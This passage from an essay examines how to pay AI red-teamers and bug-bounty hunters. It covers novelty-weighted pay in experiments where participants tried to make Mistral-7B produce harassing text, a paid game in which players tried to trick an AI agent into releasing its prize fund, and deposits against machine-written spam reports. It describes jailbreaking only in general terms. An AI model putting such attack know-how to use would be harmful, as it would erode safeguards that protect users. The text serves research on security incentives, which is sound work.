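None of these pots paid a tester more for finding something that the other testers had missed. The simplest way to reward such finds is to ask judges to pick them. For a small contest at a 2025 hacking conference, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed a panel. Judges can recognise an original idea that no formula would detect, but testers can't easily predict what a panel will like, and a panel can't read thousands of entries.

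Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, proposed a formula instead. Their paper, *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (2024), argues that a tester's reward should rise with both the harm and the novelty of what she finds. Once somebody has reported a flaw, similar reports earn less, so testers have a reason to look for different flaws without anyone directing them.

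The proposal separates the testers from the validators, who decide whether an output is harmful and how severe the harm is. The economists noted that AI companies had often asked testers to judge their own success, which would be a poor basis for paying them. An independent organiser would recruit both groups, and the model's developer would cover the cost. The developer would have a reason to test thoroughly beforehand, since each flaw outsiders found would cost it money.

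### An experiment on novelty pay

Rehse, Valet and Walter later tested the idea in two experiments. *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, Walter's doctoral thesis (2026), gives the fullest account. The three researchers recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text.

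OpenAI's moderation software scored each output for harassment from 0 to 1. A second program scored its novelty by converting the text into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then measured the distance to the most similar earlier output from the same experimental group, excluding the current chat. A score near 0 meant that somebody had already found something very similar.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group paid for harassment alone or a treatment group paid for harassment and novelty. Everyone received a fixed payment plus a bonus for the best output in each chat:

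- Control: bonus × harassment
- Treatment, April: bonus × harassment × novelty, with novelty from 0 to 1
- Treatment, July: bonus × harassment × novelty, with novelty rescaled to run from 1 to 2

An output with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty score of 0.4 would earn 0.8 of the bonus in the control group and 0.32 in the April treatment group. If the July rescaling simply added one to the novelty score, the same output would earn 1.12 of the bonus in the July treatment group. The researchers changed the scale so that novelty could only increase earnings, because in April it could only reduce them, and people who expect to earn less may not try as hard.

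They expected novelty pay to raise the product of harassment and novelty, which they called novelty-weighted harassment. It fell in both experiments:

| Average score | April, control | April, novelty pay | July, control | July, novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

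Participants who were paid for novelty produced outputs that were less harassing and hardly any more novel. They tried a wider range of prompts, but the model's answers didn't become correspondingly varied. Lower effort probably doesn't explain the result. The group paid for novelty sent fewer messages per chat than the other group in April (8.5 against 9.3), but in July the two groups sent about the same number and the gap in results remained.

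The fall in the combined score is less certain than Walter suggests. He reports strong evidence from a one-sided test, which can only detect a fall, but the researchers had predicted a rise. A two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction, gives borderline p-values of 0.050 in April and 0.074 in July. The evidence that harassment fell is stronger, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

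The cause of the fall is also unclear. The treatment group saw two scores while the control group saw one, so some people may have found the task more confusing. The July formula also raised pay and weakened the incentive to be novel. If it added one to the score, an increase in novelty from 0.35 to 0.45 raised the bonus by only 7% in July, compared with 29% in April.

### Would a minimum level of harm help?

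Multiplying the two scores lets high novelty compensate for low harm. An output scoring 0.2 for harassment and 0.9 for novelty earns as much as one with those scores reversed, although the first is much less useful to a sponsor. One remedy is to pay for novelty only above a minimum level of harm.

When Walter looked only at outputs with a harassment score of at least 0.5, novelty pay appeared to work better. Average novelty was 0.425 with novelty pay and 0.406 without it in April, and 0.419 against 0.403 in July. Novelty-weighted harassment was also higher with novelty pay in April (0.330 against 0.310), but almost the same in July. With a minimum score of 0.75, there was a clear improvement only in July.

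Walter recommends that sponsors set a minimum before they introduce novelty pay. That seems sensible, but the experiments didn't test it, because he applied the minimum to the results afterwards and nobody's pay depended on it. The comparison also leaves out the weak outputs, which were more common under novelty pay. A sponsor might get slightly more varied harmful outputs but fewer of them, and the averages don't show whether that would be a good trade.

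The results of the experiments may not apply well to professional testers. The participants were members of the public who spent about half an hour on the task, and many relied on obvious approaches that seldom worked. The better half of the participants produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment in both groups, but even they did no better with novelty pay. Experts who know several ways to attack a model might find it easier to switch when one stops earning them money. The experiments also covered only one type of harm and one model that was easy to break.

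The novelty score measures how different two texts are in meaning, so an insult about sport can look new after a hundred insults about politics, even if the same flaw in the model produced them all. A sponsor that used the score in a real programme might pay repeatedly for one flaw.

Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) claimed in an unfinished draft of the study, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, that the incentives raised novelty, but the averages in the later thesis show almost no difference. The draft's introduction also mentions "over 200 participants", although its methods section gives the same 521 and 554 as the thesis. The draft puts Prolific's minimum hourly rate at £5.46, while the thesis puts it at £6.00.

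### Paying for each step forward

*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies a different way to pay for what a contribution adds. It covers contests to improve a measured score, such as how fast a program trains a language model. Anyone can submit a change. If it beats the best score so far, the organiser publishes it and everyone builds on it. People can open as many accounts as they like, and no person decides who deserves credit.

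The sponsor fixes a price curve in advance, written Φ, which gives a dollar value to every possible score. Someone who raises the best score from a to b receives:

Φ(b) − Φ(a)

In the simplest case, each point is worth $100. If Carol raises the score from 0 to 4, she earns $400. If Alice then raises it from 4 to 9, she earns $500.

Suppose Alice holds back part of her improvement, so that she first raises the score from 4 to 6 and then from 6 to 9. She earns:

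(Φ(6) − Φ(4)) + (Φ(9) − Φ(6)) = $200 + $300 = $500

The two Φ(6) terms cancel, so she earns what she would have earned for a single step. This holds for any intermediate score and any price curve. If she submits the second step from another account, one account gets $200 and the other $300, which is the same total.

A rule that paid the square of each improvement would lack this property. Ten steps of one point would earn 10 units, while a single step of ten points would earn 100, so people would save up their improvements. Zanolini and Le consider rules that price each step by its start and end scores alone. They prove that Φ(b) − Φ(a) is the only form that discourages both splitting and merging, if scores are exact and people can split a step anywhere.

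They compare it with other rules in an example where Carol raises the score from 0 to 4 and Alice raises it to 14 in two steps of five. The table shows how each trick would change Alice's pay:

| Rule | Someone copies Alice's work and adds 0.01 | Alice uses two accounts | Alice splits one of her steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to the last person to improve the score | −$1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $600 and $400 to the two people who add most | $0 | +$400 | $0 |
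| $100 per point plus $50 per step | $0 | $0 | +$50 |
| $100 per point | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the last rule, the copier earns $1 for adding 0.01 of a point, and Alice keeps everything she has earned.

Zanolini and Le also replayed the record of QSB, a real contest to speed up a defence against quantum attacks. QSB offered prizes to the top three in each of two periods, plus a raffle. Zanolini and Le applied its $20,000 schedule to one of its two tracks. The winner of the second period on that track would have earned $6,000 with one account, but could have taken first and second prize with two, for $9,600 in total. With payment by the step, the second account would have earned them nothing extra. Zanolini and Le don't claim that anyone cheated. The published ranking combined both tracks, and the same solver came second in it.

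The sponsor still has to choose the price curve, which can matter as much as the rule. In a contest to train a language model faster, Zanolini and Le calculate that a fixed price per second saved would give 85% of the budget to the first ten of 91 improvements, while a price based on percentage improvements would give them 43%. If scores are exact, the sponsor can limit its total bill by choosing a curve that rises by no more than its budget. The rule doesn't pay people for making later improvements possible, which is hard to do when one person can credit her own second account.

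### Paying for luck

These guarantees depend on exact scores. If a program's score varies between runs, a change that does nothing will sometimes look like an improvement. When Zanolini and Le compared one run of the old version with one run of the new, a change that only renamed a variable passed 8 times out of 20. At their example price, a sponsor would have paid $8,480 for it.

More runs reduce the problem but don't remove it. Under ordinary random noise, a useless change can by chance produce any result that a good one can. A sponsor that pays for good results and never takes money back will therefore sometimes pay for luck. Since people can submit as often as they like, each attempt gives them another chance at payment with no risk of losing money.

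Zanolini and Le suggest charging for the ticket. The sponsor first tests whether a change is good enough to accept, then runs it again to decide how much to pay. The second test matters because changes that pass the first are disproportionately those that got lucky in it. In their simulation, a useless change passed 15.9% of the time and then earned about $389 on average, so each attempt was worth:

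0.159 × $389 ≈ $62

Someone who submitted 100 useless changes made $16,707 when the sponsor paid based on the original test and $6,172 when it ran a second test. Charging a fee of $62 per attempt as well reduced the profit to roughly nothing.

To set the fee, the sponsor has to know how good a useless submission can look by chance. Zanolini and Le assume that the people running the tests are honest, that errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that no submission is noisier than a limit set in advance. The last assumption is the weakest, because contestants write the code and can make its results more variable. When useless changes were twice as noisy as planned, the cheat made $10,036 despite the fee.

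Honest participants have to pay fees too. In the simulation, they spent about $124 each on fees and earned $1,005. They would have spent about $843 each if the sponsor had set the fee high enough for the noisiest programs that Zanolini and Le measured. The fee also doesn't guarantee that the sponsor stays within budget, since the prize fund ran out in 35% of simulated contests at one noise level and 42% at another.

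### Could this work for red-teaming?

Zanolini and Le studied contests to improve a score, so applying these results to red-teaming is an inference. A sponsor would first need a score that findings can raise. It could be the number of questions, from a fixed list of forbidden questions, that known jailbreaks can get a model to answer. If the sponsor pays $100 for each question answered for the first time, a tester whose jailbreak adds 30 earns $3,000, whether she reports it once, splits it into three reports, or uses two accounts.

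If the next tester's jailbreak works on the same 30 questions and two more, he earns $200. That is fair if his jailbreak is a variation on the first, but far too little if it uses a completely different technique, which might still work after the sponsor has blocked the first. The question count is the same in both cases, so the sponsor would still need someone to judge whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness.

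The rule also solves some problems that many red-teaming sponsors don't have. Copying is harder when reports are confidential, and a human reviewer can often spot a jailbreak that a tester has split into pieces. Paying by the step would probably be most useful in large automated contests, where nobody has time to read every entry.

Luck is a problem in both settings. Suppose a sponsor runs each reported attack ten times and pays $1,000 if it succeeds at least five times. An attack that works 20% of the time will pass about 3.3% of the time, so each submission is worth an average of $33 to a tester who can keep trying. A $33 fee per submission would remove that profit. The limit on noise might be easier to enforce here than in Zanolini and Le's contests, because each run can only succeed or fail. But an attack that works 49% of the time would pass about 60% of the time, and no reasonable fee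 would deter people from submitting it.

A sponsor can instead make the test harder to pass by luck. In one later Arena contest, Gray Swan required an attack to succeed in every one of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions did. As with OpenAI's biology questions, though, each extra case makes a good but imperfect attack more likely to fail.

At least one company has charged people to attack an AI system. Stormrae (2026) sold credits for a public game in which players tried to trick an AI agent into handing over its prize fund, and put 70% of the sales into the fund. The company reports that 14,959 people sent 64,526 prompts, and that five of them won a total of more than $28,000. People will evidently pay to try, at least when it feels like a game. But the charge was meant to finance the prize, not to cancel out luck, so the game doesn't show how a fee would affect professional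 testers.

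## How the size of the reward changes what is found

A tester choosing where to work can compare what she expects to earn with what she gives up. Searching makes financial sense if:

chance of being first with a valid flaw × reward > cost of her time + what she would gain elsewhere

Suppose a search takes 40 hours, a tester values her time at $30 an hour, and her next best programme would earn her $300 beyond the value of her time. She needs to expect more than $1,500 from the search to choose it. With a 10% chance of being first, a $10,000 reward is worth only $1,000 to her, so she goes elsewhere. If the sponsor doubles the reward, the search is worth $2,000 and she joins. But the larger reward may also attract other testers, and if enough join to cut her chance to 7%, the search is worth $1,400 and she leaves again.

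The sponsor influences both the reward and a tester's chance of being the first to report a flaw. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that when a sponsor is slow to fix a flaw, more testers find it and waste their time on duplicate reports. Fixing flaws faster may therefore attract some of the same people as higher pay.

Someone who stumbles on a flaw while using a product only has to decide whether to spend an hour or two writing it up. If $200 is enough to persuade her, offering $2,000 gets the sponsor the same report.

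### Elasticity

Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly the number of flaws found responds to the reward. It is the percentage change in flaws found divided by the percentage change in the reward. If the elasticity is 1, people find 10% more flaws when the reward rises by 10%, but only 2% more if it is 0.2.

Sridhar and Ng estimated the elasticity from HackerOne's records for August 2014 to January 2020, using more than 3,800 monthly counts of the valid reports that individual programmes received. At the median, the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2. They conclude that testers work largely for reasons other than money, and that companies with little to spend can still run useful bounties. A company's revenue and fame also made little difference to the number of reports.

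The low elasticity could have other explanations, such as a shortage of flaws to find. Sridhar and Ng also had no measure of severity. If a sponsor doubled its rewards and received the same number of reports about much more serious flaws, their method would show no response.

### Google raises its rewards

Google's main bounty programme had paid much the same rewards since 2013. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 (its researchers round the increase to 200%) but left rewards for the least sensitive products unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses internal data to study what happened after the increase.

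The researchers counted 957 distinct security bugs, all confirmed by Google's reviewers, from 487 testers between January 2023 and December 2024. They compared these with 367 bugs from 199 testers in two Google programmes whose rewards hadn't changed, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. They excluded bugs found through research grants or live hacking events, which Google often aims at its best testers.

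In the programme with higher rewards, the average rose from about 35 bugs a month to 48, or 37%. In the comparison programmes it rose from about 15 to 16.5, a change small enough to be chance. The researchers ran four tests on the total for the main programme:

| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of averages | Did testers find more bugs per month after the change? | 12.94 more (95% confidence interval 3.86 to 22.02) |
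| Chow test for a change point | Do two trend lines, split at July 2024, fit better than one? | Yes (p = 0.004) |
| Regression discontinuity | Did the number jump at the moment of the change? | Up 10.08, but the interval runs from −8.01 to 28.16 |
| Regression kink | Did the trend become steeper? | No clear change (p = 0.25) |

The first two tests show that testers reported more bugs after July 2024, but anything else that happened around then could have caused the increase. The regression discontinuity comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward, because it compares the end of the old trend with the start of the new one. But it can't rule out that the reward had no effect on the total. It would also miss a delayed response, and testers can take months to find a serious bug.

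The effect on the total is also in doubt because the increase disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed cloud bugs from the whole period. Google had moved its cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards in October 2024, but the main analysis counts the two programmes as one. Publicity for the new cloud programme may have brought in the extra bugs, or a large grant that December may have drawn top testers away from Google's other products.

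The average payment per bug went from $1,507 to $4,175, an increase of 177%. The elasticity for all bugs was therefore:

36.57% ÷ 177.00% ≈ 0.21

That is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate for a very different group of companies. Multiplying the number of bugs by the average payment suggests that Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. This would be poor value if the new bugs were like the old ones.

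### More of the best bugs

The new bugs were better. Google's reviewers grade each bug by tier, which reflects where it is, and by severity, which reflects what an attacker could do with it. They also mark exceptional reports as high merit.

| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 | 48.33 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
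| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The response was strongest in Tier 0, which covers products where a flaw could have global impact and where the maximum reward had more than tripled. Testers found three more Tier 0 bugs a month, and the share of all bugs that were Tier 0 rose from under 1% to nearly 7%. The discontinuity test showed a jump in July (p = 0.028), which is the best evidence in the study that the higher reward caused the change. Both Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still increased when the researchers excluded cloud products. The share of Tier 2 bugs roughly halved, so some testers probably switched from these to the most valuable ones.

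The size of the response is much less certain. Wang and colleagues put the elasticity for Tier 0 at 7.24, but the interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44 because testers had found only about one such bug every three months before the change. High merit is also partly a matter of opinion, and reviewers who knew about the new rewards may have judged reports differently.

The elasticities are also weak because they use the average amount Google paid, not the prices it advertised, and that average depends on what testers find. In the comparison programmes, it rose by 76% even though the advertised rewards stayed the same. Part of the 177% increase in the main programme may therefore come from better bugs, so a sponsor shouldn't use 0.21 to predict the effect of changing its advertised rewards.

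### Who found them

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had sent Google a report before it raised its rewards, from newcomers. Veterans found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after the increase than before. They may always have been able to find such bugs but thought the old rewards too low to justify the effort.

After the rewards rose, the number of newcomers per month hardly changed, and the vast majority never found a confirmed bug. But a small group found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of the most productive had moved from another Google programme. It is impossible to tell from the data whether they were more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder because the rewards were higher, or had left other companies' bounties.

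If the bug hunters left other bounties, Google gained partly at its competitors' expense. The researchers knew of no major increase at a competing programme during the period, so Google's rewards rose relative to everyone else's. A sponsor that raises its rewards when its rivals do may get less for its money.

Wang and colleagues suggest two kinds of tester. Professionals look for bugs as a major source of income and respond to higher pay. Incidental testers report bugs they come across while using a product, and need only enough money to make the paperwork worthwhile. This would explain why reports of the best bugs increased so much more than the total. It also supports Google's decision to raise the highest rewards and leave the lowest unchanged.

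### Why testers move on

A sponsor can also expect fewer finds as its bounty programme ages. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Most had a rush of finds within weeks of launch. On average, the rate of finds then fell in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the rate at ten weeks was about 40% of the rate at one week.

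An individual tester runs out of finds much faster. For her kth find in a single programme, Maillart and colleagues estimated:

- Total earned so far: proportional to k^1.40
- Frequency of getting that far: proportional to k^−1.85
- The two multiplied together: proportional to k^−0.45

Within a single programme, testers who reach ten finds have earned about 25 times as much as they had after one, because later finds tend to pay better. But a tenth find is about 71 times as rare as a first, so the expected payoff falls by almost two-thirds. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rises slowly with the number of finds, k, in proportion to k^0.19. A tester therefore does better by moving between programmes than by continuing to search one.

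The researchers had no record of the hours people worked, so their data don't distinguish a tester who stopped after three finds because she was bored from one whoLogged three finds, searched for another month and found nothing more. The estimates describe how many flaws testers found, which is not quite the same as how hard the next flaw was to find.

Maillart and colleagues recommend that sponsors put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping their best performers. Each tester has particular skills and habits, and once she has tried them all on a product, someone else is more likely to find the next flaw. In their data, a programme with twice as many testers had about 2.1 times as many finds, although an attractive programme may get more of both.

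When Google raised its rewards, its veterans found more of the best bugs, which complicates this advice. One possible reason is that Google's products are large and change constantly, so testers don't run out of bugs to find. Another is that higher rewards make veterans' harder ideas worth trying. I expect both to be true of a large software company, but a sponsor with one small product may gain more from newcomers.

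### Raising the reward over time

Sponsors can try to keep testers interested by paying more for later finds. By Maillart and colleagues' figures, a sponsor would have to pay someone with ten finds about 71 times as much in total as someone with one to keep the expected payoff constant, compared with 25 times at actual prices. They doubt that sponsors could sustain even the existing growth in payments. More money also won't help if a tester has run out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues suggest raising rewards temporarily after a major update, when new code brings new flaws, and lowering them when the sponsor has more reports than it can handle.

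A reward can also rise until somebody claims it. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Ozment in which the price of a flaw starts low and rises at a steady rate, and only the first person to report it gets paid. The price then adjusts to the difficulty of the search, so the sponsor doesn't have to guess it. A tester who has already found the flaw might wait for a better price, but she gets nothing if someone else reports it first. Suppose the reward rises by $100 a week and there is a 10% chance each week that someone else reports the flaw. At $500, waiting a week has an expected value of 0.9 × $600 = $540, so she waits. At $2,000, it has an expected value of 0.9 × $2,100 = $1,890, so she reports at once. The two choices are equal at $900. The scheme is hard to set up well because the sponsor has to choose the starting price and the rate of increase without knowing how many rivals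 the tester has.

Competition from new programmes may also push rewards up. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing one. Sridhar and Ng found no such effect in a larger dataset. They suggest, convincingly, that private programmes have a steadier group of testers, whereas Maillart and colleagues looked only at public ones. Their other objection, that companies may start bounties because existing ones are getting a lot of reports, is weaker. That would make launches and reports rise together, which would tend to hide a loss of testers rather than create the appearance of one.

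### Racing against attackers

So far, every flaw a tester reports has counted as a gain for the sponsor. Some economists also consider who would have found the flaw if the tester had not. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a race between ethical testers and attackers in which only the first to find a severe flaw gets anything. In this model, a higher bounty makes the testers search harder, so they find the flaw first more often.

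Each side's effort depends on its prize divided by its cost of searching. For testers, the prize is the bounty plus any gain in reputation. For attackers, it is what they expect to make from the flaw. With five people on each side and a 50% chance that the product contains a severe flaw, the model gives these results, in its own abstract units:

| Testers' prize ÷ cost | Attackers' prize ÷ cost | Chance that a tester finds an existing flaw first |
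|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 42% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 16 | 10 | 58% |

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that people cannot change sides, so the bounty works only by making honest testers try harder. The second is that the two sides' chances of finding a severe flaw always add up to 100%, so somebody is certain to find any that exists. In reality, a flaw can go undiscovered for years, and a report of one that no attacker would have found is worth less to the sponsor than the model implies.

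*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* drops the first assumption. In its model, anyone who finds the flaw either reports it or misuses it, whichever pays more. Because the sponsor offers everyone the same reward, the best reward can be lower when the crowd is larger.

A simplified example shows how. A flaw would cost the sponsor $20,000 if someone misused it. Ten people could make just under $5,000 by misusing it, while a number of casual testers have no use for it and would report it for $1,000. Everyone is equally likely to find it first. A $5,000 reward persuades all of them to report, so the sponsor always pays $5,000. A $1,000 reward persuades only the casual testers. The expected cost of the lower reward depends on how many of them there are:

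- 10 casual testers: (50% × $20,000) + (50% × $1,000) = $10,500
- 190 casual testers: (5% × $20,000) + (95% × $1,000) = $1,950

With a small crowd, the sponsor should pay $5,000. Once there are 38 or more casual testers, $1,000 is cheaper, because most of the $5,000 rewards would go to people who would have accepted less. At that point, however, there is still about a one-in-five chance that someone misuses the flaw, so $1,000 is not the safest reward for users.

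In the full model, people can also search harder when the reward rises, so a wider range of outcomes is possible. As the crowd grows, the best reward may fall and then partly recover, drop to zero if the casual testers are inefficient, or rise throughout if misusing the flaw isn't worth much. Zhang, Demirezen and Kumar (2025) similarly conclude in *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective?* that more testers, or better ones, don't necessarily lead to a higher bounty or a lower total cost.

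Instead of offering a single reward, a sponsor can pay less for less work. Apple, for instance, has offered at most half the maximum reward for a report with a basic demonstration instead of a working attack. This discourages casual testers from joining in large numbers and keeps the full reward for people with more valuable skills.

### Does a bounty replace the sponsor's own testing?

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* predicts that a sponsor will search less once it offers a bounty, because outsiders become more likely to find the flaw first and their finding it does less harm if they report it. This prediction assumes that the sponsor and the outsiders are looking for the same flaw at the same time. The model still predicts better security overall, because the sponsor saves a bounty payment whenever its own staff find the flaw first.

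Gal-Or and colleagues model a company deciding how long to test a product before release. Testing longer finds more flaws but loses sales. A bounty reduces the expected cost of any severe flaw that remains, which makes further testing less valuable, so the company releases earlier. They caution against reading this as advice, because the result depends on the company being able to check reports and repair flaws promptly, and they regard a bounty as an addition to thorough testing, not a replacement for it.

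*An economic analysis of third-party software reliability improvement* (Zhou, Ma and Feng, 2023) models a platform that decides whether to launch a bounty and a separate software vendor that decides whether to take part. In the model, their interests sometimes conflict, and under certain conditions the bounty makes the software less reliable.

### Applying this to AI flaws

All of the field data above come from software security, so they don't show how testers respond to higher rewards for jailbreaks or other harmful model behaviour. That response could be larger or smaller than the low elasticity for ordinary bugs suggests. Testers can often reword one jailbreak into dozens, as the $50 prizes at DEF CON showed, so higher rewards for minor AI flaws might bring far more reports than an elasticity of 0.2 implies. Serious flaws can be much harder to find. A larger prize might have persuaded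 the testers who failed to break Anthropic's prototype classifiers to continue, but nobody knows whether they would have succeeded.

The decline in finds after a launch may also differ for AI. Fixing a software bug usually leaves the rest of the program unchanged, whereas a new model or classifier can change which attacks work. Each new version might therefore attract testers much as a new programme does. If so, a sponsor would do better to raise rewards briefly at each release than to increase them steadily.

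Most of the data also predate the widespread use of AI to find bugs. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because in 2025 testers began to use AI tools more widely, other companies raised their rewards, and machine-written reports added to reviewers' work. If a tool cuts the search in the opening example from 40 hours to four, the tester's time costs $120 instead of $1,200. With the same 10% chance of being first and the same $300 on offer elsewhere, she would search for any reward above $4,200, down from $15,000. But her chance of being first falls if her rivals use the tool too, and the tool may also make other programmes more profitable for her.

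AI tools help attackers as well as testers. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, if AI reduces attackers' costs by more than testers' costs, the sponsor has to offer a higher bounty for severe flaws. If it reduces both equally, the race between attackers and testers speeds up but otherwise changes little.

A sponsor that changes its rewards, as OpenAI did in 2026, could measure the effect on findings directly. It would need to publish the number of valid findings each month by severity, before and after the change, and the same figures for a programme whose rewards stayed the same.

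## Keeping out false and worthless reports

When anyone can send a report, testers have a reason to send weak ones. If the sponsor accepts a weak report, the tester gets paid. If not, she has lost only the few minutes it took to write, while the sponsor has paid someone to read it, try to reproduce the flaw and explain the rejection. Higher rewards make this worse because they make it worthwhile to send reports that are less likely to be accepted.

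Bug-bounty platforms received many invalid reports before AI was used to write them. According to figures collected in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016), Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. HackerOne's share was 54% before the platform began to tackle the problem in 2015. Some of these reports were spam, and others came from testers who hadn't read the scope or who forwarded whatever an automated scanner flagged.

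### Why testers don't check first

Laszka and colleagues use a simple model to explain why testers forward unchecked findings. A tester spends t hours looking for possible flaws and v hours checking them. She finds D(t) possible flaws, of which a share Φ are real. If the bounty is b and an hour of her time is worth W, her net gain is:

b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

Checking time, v, only lowers the participant's payoff. The sponsor pays her for real flaws whether or not she weeds out false ones, so she does best to submit every report unchecked.

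Suppose a researcher has 50 possible flaws, ten of them real, and the bounty is $500 for each real one. Checking each flaw takes half an hour, and her time is worth $30 an hour, so checking them all costs her $750. She earns $5,000 in bounties whether she checks them or submits all 50 unchecked. If she doesn't check them, the sponsor has to deal with 40 false reports at $100 each, for a total of $4,000. Her checking would save the sponsor that money, but nobody pays her to do it.

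### Machine-written reports

Language models can write a plausible report in seconds, which has made the imbalance much larger. The project behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, suffered badly. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. From April 2019, its bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Over 15% of submissions described a real vulnerability in the bounty's earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, so the team had to read at least 20 reports to find one vulnerability, up from about seven.

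In January 2026 the team received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Some described real bugs and so took a while to assess, but none was a vulnerability. Stenberg had already tried less drastic remedies. LWN, a free-software news site, reports that he added a form requiring testers to declare any use of AI, but that people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped but not enough.

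The bounty ended on 31 January, and curl moved its reporting to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the move was a mistake, and from 1 March the project took reports through HackerOne again, still without paying for them. The number of reports fell substantially at first, but by about the middle of the year Stenberg was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. These reports were much better than before. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities.

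It is hard to tell how much of this was due to ending the bounty. Stenberg dates the rise in quality to around March, only weeks after the payments stopped, and better AI tools could explain it just as well. Money can't fully explain the earlier spam either, because HackerOne found that report volume stayed flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that pay bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, while curl's rose sharply. The later flood also shows that good reports can overwhelm a sponsor, and rules against spam won't prevent that.

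Other projects also say that reports take less work to write than to check. *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*, which announces the end of a bounty for the cryptocurrency Zcash, argues that people can now attempt in hours what used to take days or weeks, while humans still have to check the results. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026) reports that the foundation's own agents found real vulnerabilities, but most of their findings were false. Even a strong model makes such mistakes. When Anthropic's Mythos scanned curl, the team accepted one of its five findings as a vulnerability, according to a post by Stenberg that the blogger Michael Tsai quotes.

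### What a deposit changes

A sponsor can make bad reports expensive by requiring a deposit, which the tester loses if the sponsor rejects her report and gets back if the sponsor accepts it. The fee that Zanolini and Le propose for noisy scores, by contrast, would apply to every tester.

Let R be the reward, d the deposit, c the cost of writing the report, and p the chance that the sponsor accepts it. The report is worth sending if:

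pR − (1 − p)d − c > 0

This rearranges to:

p > (c + d) / (R + d)

The table applies this to a reward of $5,000 and a machine-written report that costs $1:

| Deposit | Lowest chance of acceptance worth trying | Reports per accepted one at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.02% | 5,000 |
| $50 | 1.0% | 99 |
| $500 | 9.1% | 11 |
| $1,249 | 20% | 5 |

Without a deposit, someone who sends 1,000 reports, each with a 0.1% chance of acceptance, can expect to make $4,000. With a $50 deposit on each report, she can expect to lose almost $46,000. But a tester who sends one report with a 5% chance of acceptance still gains on average, because the expected bounty of $200 is more than the deposit.

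The sponsor's own costs determine whether it wants that guess. If it pays $5,000 for a valid report that is worth $6,000 to it, it gains $1,000. If checking any report costs $200, the sponsor benefits only from reports with at least a 20% chance of being valid, ignoring any deposits it keeps. A small deposit such as $50 stops mass submission, but submitters still gain on average from sending reports with a 1% to 20% chance of being valid, and the sponsor loses money on those.

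A flat deposit also affects the least important reports most. With a $50 deposit, the threshold is 17% for a $250 reward and only 0.5% for a $10,000 one. This gives testers more reason to exaggerate severity, and LWN already quotes a complaint that every report is labelled critical. A sponsor could instead charge a deposit that rises with the severity the tester claims. A 20% threshold requires a deposit of about a quarter of the reward. The deposit has to be larger if the sponsor also pays referral rewards, since a false report can then earn money for several people.

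### Honest testers who stay away

So far, p has been the chance that the sponsor accepts a report, which is lower than the chance that the flaw is real if reviewers make mistakes. Let q be the chance that the flaw is real and e the chance that the sponsor wrongly rejects a real flaw. If the sponsor never accepts a false report, then p = q(1 − e), and the tester should report only if:

q > (c + d) / ((R + d)(1 − e))

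With a $1,249 deposit, the tester in the table needs to be 20% sure of her flaw. A 30% chance of wrongful rejection raises that to 29%.

The burden is heavier for some testers than for others. Suppose two testers each spend $300 worth of time writing a report for the $5,000 reward. One is a veteran who is 90% sure that the flaw she found is real. It is a familiar kind of flaw, and the sponsor wrongly rejects only 5% of those. The other is a newcomer who is 60% sure of an unusual flaw. Reviewers have never seen anything like it and would reject it 60% of the time even if it is real.

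| Tester | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain, no deposit | Expected gain, $1,249 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, familiar flaw | 85.5% | $3,975 | $3,794 |
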